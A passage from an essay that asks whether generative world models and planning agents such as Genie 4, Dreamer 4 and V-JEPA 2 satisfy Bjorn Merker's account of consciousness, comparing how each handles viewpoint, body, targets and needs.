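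Genie therefore does produce some movements of the body at the viewpoint, and the second premise would be false if it meant otherwise. It can instead mean that these movements don't depend on anything at stake for Genie. If the wand points at a porcelain peacock rather than a porcelain dog, it does so because that movement was likely given the prompt and the earlier frames. Merker's best word for what the selection triangle contributes was "consequentiality", by which he meant the innate or learned grounds on which something might matter to an animal, and the peacock doesn't matter to Genie on any such grounds.

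This is still where the premise is most likely to need revision. An interactive generator that supplied more and more of a body's movements would increasingly contain a policy for choosing actions, learned from the people in its training videos. Those people's glances and gestures arose from their needs, but the generator would reproduce the pattern without the needs. Someone who thinks a good enough copy of a motive is a motive will find the argument weaker as this trend continues.

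#### Plans from Gemini

A second objection is that Gemini plans events for Genie 4 as the world changes. But a plan for a bridge to collapse doesn't determine whether the person at the viewpoint runs.

Google DeepMind's robotics experiment is a harder case because Gemini 4 Argon chooses actions for a body in the world that Genie 4 simulates. Gemini writes a detailed plan for completing a task, and Genie receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. If we count the two models as a single system, it has both a simulated world and a planner.

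The combination of Gemini and Genie lacks the common space that the selection triangle depends on. In the earlier example of the thirsty animal, turning 90° reversed the choice between water and food because posture, targets and needs all affected one score. A caption such as "pick up the pipette" contains no distances or angles. Genie has to work out the reach, and Gemini can't tell from the caption whether another pipette would have been easier to get to. Gemini does get some information back, since it can monitor the scene and revise its steps, but the arrangement is more like a director watching a stage than a body map inside a world map. The researchers also supply the task, so the system isn't ranking needs of its own.

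The pair is still closer to Merker's description than Genie alone. Engineers could bring it closer by mounting the camera on the robot's head and letting the planner work directly on the generator's internal representation of the scene. The result would belong with agents that use a world model to plan their own actions, and the realism of its video would be irrelevant.

#### Choices from the user

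The user has needs, picks targets and decides where to go, so the user and Genie together arguably have everything the theory requires. The user's being a separate object doesn't alone rule this out, because Merker's 2013 account also places the selector and the estimate in separate structures.

The colliculus sends pointers to the pulvinar, the estimate influences the next selection, and the animal's needs affect the result. By contrast, a user sends Genie a key press after the user's brain has already used its own simulated world to make the decision. Genie returns a picture, which the user's brain treats much as it treats light from a window. The combined system contains a reality space that meets Merker's definition, but that space is in the user's brain.

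If a thirsty person hands the controls to a sleepy one, or to SIMA, Genie continues the scene from the same frames. Nothing in Genie has to change, even though the needs behind the commands are now completely different. If choices made outside the system were enough to satisfy the role reading, a flight simulator would satisfy it whenever a pilot sat down at the controls.

### Could a character qualify instead?

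Genie 4 also generates people, who can speak with the user. One of Google DeepMind's prompts describes a crowded Japanese railway platform in the 1980s, where an inspector stands near the camera and observes the scene. If the inspector noticed a child near the edge, called out and hurried over, a single body would appear to have a target, an action and a motive.

If anything here were conscious according to Merker's theory, it would be the inspector, not Genie as a whole. But the role reading requires a viewpoint and choices in the same place. Genie draws the platform from the viewpoint of the camera, which makes no choices. The inspector seems to make choices, but nobody sees the view from the inspector's position, and the inspector may not have a viewpoint.

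The inspector might have a viewpoint that never appears on the screen. Keeping track of what people can see and what they want helps to predict how they behave. A network that did this extremely well might represent directions from the inspector's head, give more weight to the child than to the luggage, and use both to work out the inspector's next step. The network would then contain a small simulation of the kind Merker describes, although the larger simulation around it is not of that kind.

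Convincing behaviour can also come from much less. A novelist can write a thirsty character without working out the angle of every glass in the room. People in dreams seem to speak and act for their own reasons, yet few of us think they have experiences separate from the dreamer's. A video model trained on many scenes of people rushing towards children can generate another such scene without representing the platform from the runner's position.

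Researchers with access to the network could test for the difference. They could hide a suitcase behind a pillar, where the camera could see it but the inspector could not, and check over many trials whether the inspector acted as if it were out of sight. They could also train a probe on the network's activity to read the suitcase's direction relative to the inspector's head, then alter that part of the activity to see whether the inspector walked somewhere else. Positive results would show that the character's behaviour depends on a space centred on the character. Researchers would still need to look for something that functions as a need and affects more than the next line of dialogue.

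Present systems are unlikely to contain a conscious character. Google DeepMind lists interactions among users, several independent agents and a shared environment as an unsolved research problem, and a session lasts about a minute. However, the role reading does not rule out a conscious character in principle, and a better generator would be more likely to contain one. Genie's own lack of choice would not count against that character being conscious.

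### If history matters

The argument from history resembles the argument from role but looks to the past:

1. A simulation is conscious only if evolution, learning or design shaped it to serve the choices of the system it belongs to.
2. Nothing shaped Genie's simulation to serve choices of Genie's own.
3. Therefore Genie is not conscious.

Google did build Genie with choices in mind, but they are the choices of other agents. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present world models as a way to train AI agents in an unlimited range of simulated environments, and Google DeepMind expects agents such as SIMA to learn new skills in Genie 4's worlds. Whether Genie has the right history therefore depends on the words "the system it belongs to". Without them, Genie would qualify, but so would a flight simulator or a street map. Merker doesn't spell out this restriction, and he didn't need to, because all his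 examples are animals whose simulations serve their own needs.

Genie's format has a second link with action. People tend to film from about eye level and point the camera at whatever interests them. A model trained on such footage learns a layout that comes, indirectly, from human bodies and needs. In that sense, even Genie's first-person view derives from the needs of action control, but only as a copy. It is like a plaster cast of a wing, which has a shape that comes from flight but, unlike an ostrich's wing, has no ancestors that flew.

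The first premise is the weaker one. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate would flinch, look for food and talk just as he did. On the history reading it would have no experiences, at least to begin with, because nothing had shaped its brain for a purpose. Some philosophers accept such results, but Merker's remarks about machines count against the history reading. He allows that an efficient enough device would be conscious because of the simulator inside it, and he doesn't ask about the device's history.

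A more general objection is that what a structure does now may not depend on what it evolved to do. Two of the three small bones in the human middle ear descend from bones that formed the jaw joint in our distant ancestors. Their role in feeding helps explain why we have them, but we can hear without chewing. Similarly, the reality space might have evolved because it helped animals choose, yet produce experience through its layout alone.

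This objection is a good reply to anyone who argues that consciousness needs choice because it evolved to serve choice, since Merker's evolutionary story can't establish that by itself. But it doesn't restore the case for Genie, because Merker includes motivational bias and premotor output in his description of how the simulation works today. Restoring that case would require showing that experience can remain when both are gone. The recovered patient who said that nothing had mattered while she lay mute suggests that experience can survive with very little motivation. She still followed conversations, however, so she had not lost selection altogether.

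### A theory that requires an embodied agent

Another theory is more explicit about whose actions count. *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)* (Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, 2026) describes consciousness as what it feels like to be a certain kind of world model in operation. The model has to represent space, time and cause coherently, and it has to model the "sensorium" of an embodied agent, meaning everything the agent senses, including the state of its own body. The agent perceives when its senses supply the model with data and imagines when they don't.

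Safron and colleagues compare experience to a "deep fake" made by generative AI, but they add that a deep fake consists of pixels, whereas the brain generates likely states of a whole sensing body, with touch and inner feelings as well as sights and sounds. Genie 4 generates pictures and sound. It can show a rider's hands tightening on the reins, but it doesn't generate the strain in the rider's arms.

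The brain's model also settles on the most probable state, much like Merker's global best estimate. In the example of the unopened door, such a model would settle on the kitchen every time, because the kitchen has a probability of 0.6 and the stairwell 0.4. But Genie would produce a stairwell in about 40 sessions out of 100.

The more important requirement is that the model both inform the agent's cycle of acting and perceiving and be informed by it, quickly enough to affect what the agent does next. Genie is fast enough, since a key press changes the picture within a fraction of a second and the picture affects the next key press. But the agent that perceives and acts in this cycle is the user. A richer or more unified generator would not satisfy Safron and colleagues either, because they argue that a system could integrate any amount of information, or broadcast it widely among its parts,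 and still have no experience if it lacked grounding in a body.

The theory therefore includes the connection with action that Merker sometimes leaves out when he discusses format. This makes its conclusion about Genie clearer but adds no independent evidence for it. Safron and colleagues combine existing theories and propose future tests with machines, but they report no experiment that settles whether experience needs an embodied agent.

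They also think that networks without internal feedback loops, such as the transformers behind language models, lack properties that consciousness requires, even if they can imitate the outputs of networks that have such loops. Genie is a less clear case than a plain one-way network because it generates each frame from the frames it has already produced. If Genie works as Genie 2 did, this loop runs through finished frames, not continuous activity inside the network. Google hasn't published enough about Genie 4's design to say more.

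Safron and colleagues allow that a sufficiently rich virtual body might be enough for consciousness, and they reject the idea that a process is unreal merely because it happens in a simulation. This leaves room for a conscious character in a generated world, provided the character had its own model of its body and surroundings and used it to act. It also makes an agent that plans with its own world model a better candidate than Genie, even if the agent generates much worse images.

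## Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2: agents that choose actions with a world model

Genie simulates a world but doesn't choose actions. Some AI agents do both, though their simulations may not have the layout that Merker's theory requires. Two examples from 2025 are Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2. Dreamer 4 learns a policy by practising in an imagined world. V-JEPA 2 can plan a robot's movements without a learned policy, by predicting the results of possible movements.

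### Practising in an imagined game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 the task of finding diamonds in Minecraft. A player has to collect wood to make a pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and use the stone pickaxe to mine iron for a third, because only an iron pickaxe can extract a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, without practising in the game.

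Dreamer 4 learns in three stages. A transformer first learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, much as Genie 2 does. The researchers then give the same transformer an extra input for the current task, such as mining iron ore, and train it to predict what the player will do and when the task will succeed. Success counts as a reward. At this point Dreamer 4 has a policy that only imitates people.

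In the last stage, the researchers freeze the transformer and train the policy inside it. The policy picks an action, the world model generates what follows, and the reward predictor scores the result. Another small network estimates the total future reward, multiplying each reward by 0.997 for each step until it arrives. At 20 steps per second, a reward of 1 counts as 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 0.55, if it is ten seconds away, and about 0.03 if it is a minute away. When an imagined sequence goes better than the network estimated, the policy becomes more likely to choose those actions again.

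Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games. None of the agents that Hafner and colleagues compared it with found any. Iron pickaxes allow a firmer comparison because the agents made them more often. Dreamer 4 made one in 29% of games, taking about 13 minutes on average. Before it practised in imagination, the same agent made one in 17% of games and took about 17 minutes.

After training, the policy chooses actions using the transformer's internal activity, which represents the last 9.6 seconds of the real game. It doesn't need to generate imagined games first. Merker's reality space likewise reflects the animal's present circumstances, and he thinks imagination came later. Its counterpart in Dreamer 4 is therefore the running representation of the present, not the imagined games.

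Dreamer 4's policy and world model share a network. The part that handles the task can use everything in the simulation, but the simulation receives no information about the task. As with Genie, giving the world model the goal as well as the action would not change its prediction.

Hafner and colleagues made the connection one-way to avoid what they call causal confusion. In the recordings, people who are mining iron have usually found some. A world model with access to the task could therefore learn to predict iron wherever the agent was looking for it, and the policy would then practise in an unrealistic world. Merker's simulation needs similar protection, since thirst should make water matter more without adding water where there is none. Dreamer 4's design is compatible with that, although its bias changes how the policy uses the simulation, not the simulated world itself.

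The shared network also makes Dreamer 4 fit the history reading better than Genie does. That reading requires something to have shaped the simulation for the system's own choices. In the second stage, training adjusts the transformer to predict actions and rewards as well as frames, so its representation of the game depends partly on what is useful for choosing actions.

### Planning without pictures

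V-JEPA 2 is Meta's successor to V-JEPA, the model that could pick out physically impossible videos. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of video to fill in missing parts of a clip. Like its predecessor, it predicts abstract features, not pixels. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network predicts the features of the next frame from the current frame, the gripper's position and a possible movement. They call the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

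To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a picture of the result they want. The system looks for the movement that minimises this quantity:

distance to goal = |features predicted after the movement − features of the goal picture|

Suppose there were only two features, with values of 5 and 2 in the goal picture. If the system predicts 2 and 2 after a move left, the distance is 3 + 0 = 3. If it predicts 4 and 2 after a move right, the distance is 1 + 0 = 1, so it moves right. It then takes a new picture and plans again. The real system describes each picture with about 360,000 numbers. It tries 800 candidate movements, generates more like the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.

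Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. An agent trained by imitation succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. These percentages are rough because each laboratory ran ten trials per object, but the difference is large.

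V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each movement. When the researchers planned with Cosmos, a video generator, each movement took four minutes and the robot never completed the pick-and-place task. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of generating video. Still, V-JEPA 2-AC shows that an agent can use a world model to choose actions without generating video.

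*World Models*, a survey of the field, describes this approach as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant" (*World Models*, 2026). But something can be relevant to an animal without being predictable. V-JEPA 2 can ignore the exact position of each blade of grass because it is hard to predict, but an animal that ignored a wasp's path for the same reason might get stung. Merker's simulation has to weight things by how much they matter to the animal's needs, and learning to predict doesn't provide that weighting.

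A more recent system, *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), builds "world-action models" on features of this kind. A learned policy could replace the slow search for each movement, but it would not by itself give the robot any needs.

### Targets, body and needs

Merker's selection triangle requires that needs, targets and bodily actions constrain one another in a common space. Both agents have something that corresponds to each of the three.

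| | Dreamer 4 | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything in the game that would complete the task, such as one of several trees | The arrangement of objects in the goal picture |
| State of the body | Recent actions, and whatever the screen shows of the character's hand and tools | The gripper's position, angle and opening |
| Needs | One task at a time, from a list | One goal picture at a time |
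| Output | Key presses and mouse movements | A change in the gripper's position, angle or opening |

In Dreamer 4, targets and actions can constrain each other. Suppose the character has to collect wood and could get it from one tree in 5 seconds or from another in 10. Later rewards count for less, so the two rewards count as 0.74 and 0.55, and the first tree is better. If the character has already turned and started towards the second tree, that tree might be quicker and therefore the better choice. The choice depends on posture, as in the example of the thirsty animal. Nobody has tested whether Dreamer 4 chooses between trees in this way, but its training favours doing so, and the agent reaches its goals sooner after practising in imagination.

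V-JEPA 2-AC represents the target and the expected result of each movement in the same set of features, so it can compare them directly. Allowing such comparisons is much of the purpose of Merker's common space. But the goal picture fixes the target in advance, so the system chooses only the action. If the picture shows the gripper holding the cup, the system will not switch to the box, even if the box is closer.

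Both systems get their needs from outside. To find a diamond, Dreamer 4 follows 25 steps that the researchers wrote, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. For pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC receives three goal pictures and switches from one to the next on a fixed schedule.

Dreamer 4 relies heavily on its list. Hafner and colleagues also tested imitation agents built on the world model, with and without task instructions. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games with instructions, compared with 0.1% without them. The skills for each step are of little use unless something determines which step comes next, and in Dreamer 4 the researchers set that order in advance.

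A reward that applies to only one task at a time is therefore not a substitute for competing needs. It measures how well the agent is mining iron, but not whether the agent should be mining iron. The training rule also leaves out how much better or worse a result was than expected, partly to give every task equal attention. Merker's common currency is meant to do the opposite, by letting a strong need outweigh a weak one.

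Minecraft characters get hungry, but none of Dreamer 4's 20 tasks is to eat. The policy may have learned to eat from recordings of players, and starvation would interrupt its current task. Hunger could then influence its choices, but only as an obstacle to that task.

An engineer could remove this limit by defining a reward that depends on several levels, such as hunger and injury, that rise and fall during the game. A policy trained on it would have to choose between food and shelter as well as between one tree and another, and the same scores would reflect its needs, its position and the available targets. This would add the missing side of the triangle without a new kind of world model.

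### Where each agent looks from

Dreamer 4 was trained on first-person recordings of Minecraft, so its viewpoint is normally in the character's head. It turns the view by moving the mouse and digs whichever block is at the centre of the screen, so it has to look at something before it can act on it. Merker gives gaze the same leading role in animals. His ego-centre is the place where gaze movements originate, and Dreamer 4's viewpoint fits that description much better than a Genie camera that someone else steers.

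Dreamer 4 has very little body around this viewpoint. It has no sense of touch or posture, and the screen usually shows only a hand or a tool. Walking forward in Minecraft means walking in the direction of the view, so the agent never has to distinguish turning its head from turning its whole body. In the earlier example, that distinction was the difference between reaching the door and reaching the lamp.

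Dreamer 4's world model also has a short memory of 9.6 seconds, compared with about a minute for Genie 3. People who played inside the world model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, and the tests included looking away from objects and back again. But if Dreamer 4 puts down a crafting table and faces the other way for 15 seconds, it no longer has any frame that shows the table, whereas the real game's software still has the table stored. Even within the 9.6 seconds, the network might keep the table in a stable map or just retain the old frames, and the published tests don't distinguish the two.

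V-JEPA 2-AC has nearly the opposite strengths. It receives measurements from a real body, although they describe only the arm's gripper. Its camera stands to one side and doesn't move, so the picture of the room stays still and the system never faces the problem that Merker thinks a movement-stabilised world evolved to solve.

The fixed camera also causes a problem, because the robot measures its gripper's position from the base of the arm, while the system's images come from the camera. The system has to infer from the picture which way a command will move the gripper, often without the base in view. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the system gave its best rating to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

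Merker's nested format avoids this mismatch by giving the body and the world a shared set of coordinates, with the origin in the simulated head. V-JEPA 2-AC has a body and a scene, but its viewpoint isn't attached to the arm or anything else the system controls. Dreamer 4 comes closer because it uses its viewpoint for its own actions, but it lacks most of the body, and its world doesn't last when out of view.

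### Choosing in one model and simulating in another

Google DeepMind's agent SIMA chooses moves in Genie's worlds, but the two are separate models. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the current version as a Gemini model trained to play video games. It receives an instruction and a stream of frames and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the internal activity that Genie 3 generates the frames from, and it can play an ordinary video game through the same interface.

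When SIMA 2 practises in a new world, one model sets it tasks and another scores its attempts. When Genie 3 generates that world, the parts of the selection triangle are spread over four models, which exchange words, scores, pictures and key presses. Any common space would have to be inside SIMA, which combines the instruction with the images it receives, but the published design doesn't establish that SIMA lays out a body and a world around a viewpoint. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent also has a relatively short memory and still has difficulty with precise movements.

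SIMA specifies every key press, but when Gemini 4 Argon writes a robot's plan as captions, Genie 4 generates the robot's movements. The robot exists only in the simulation, and Google DeepMind presents the experiment as a way to create simulations for robotics.

### A Genie inside the agent

Andreas Chatzopoulos, of the University of Gothenburg, has proposed putting the two together. *Simulation Gap* (Chatzopoulos, 2026), a talk to the Swedish Congress of Philosophy, starts from active inference, a theory on which organisms try to keep their predictions in line with what they sense, either by revising the predictions or by acting to change the world. The theory describes an organism's beliefs as probabilities, but Chatzopoulos argues that it doesn't explain why those probabilities should appear to anyone as a surrounding world.

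The suggested remedy is to treat experience as a simulation that has a viewpoint and depends on what the organism plans to do. Genie shows that a network can turn predictions into a scene one can explore. Chatzopoulos therefore asks what would follow if an agent had a system like Genie inside it and used it to generate worlds.

Dreamer 4 already comes close to this. Its world model is a video generator that people can play in, and its policy is part of the same network. Genie can generate a far wider range of scenes, but Merker's description doesn't require variety. The proposal needs several additions to meet that description, and they are easier to picture in a household robot with a Genie-like generator inside it.

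The generator would first have to perceive its surroundings. Genie makes up whatever is behind an unopened door, which is acceptable in a game, but the robot's simulation has to match its actual kitchen. Signals from the robot's cameras and touch sensors would have to correct the simulation continuously, so that it gives a single best estimate of the present. Chatzopoulos ties experience to what an organism would expect to happen if it acted in a certain way. Merker's simulation can inform such expectations, but it represents where the cup is now, not each of the places it could end up.

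The simulation would also need a body, with the viewpoint fixed in its head and limb positions estimated from the robot's own sensors. When the robot turned away from the stove, the simulation would have to keep the stove's place in the same coordinates and update the direction to it as the robot moved.

Then the robot would need to have needs that affected its choices. Its battery might be running low while one of its motors was overheating. The low battery would give more weight to the charger, and the hot motor would give more weight to places where the robot could stop and cool down. The robot would compare possible targets and movements in the simulated space, taking its current posture into account, and choose one of each. The command to turn would come from that comparison, and the simulation would use a copy of the command to keep the kitchen still as the robot turned.

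The robot would not have to render the kitchen as video. Chatzopoulos emphasises that Genie produces fully rendered scenes, but Dreamer 4's policy works from the network's internal representation, and the researchers turn its imagined games into video so that people can watch them. If the robot did produce a finished picture internally, some other part of it would still have to interpret that picture. Merker's description is about how the simulation arranges the body and the world and what it does for the animal, so a robot with all these additions could meet it without producing any video.
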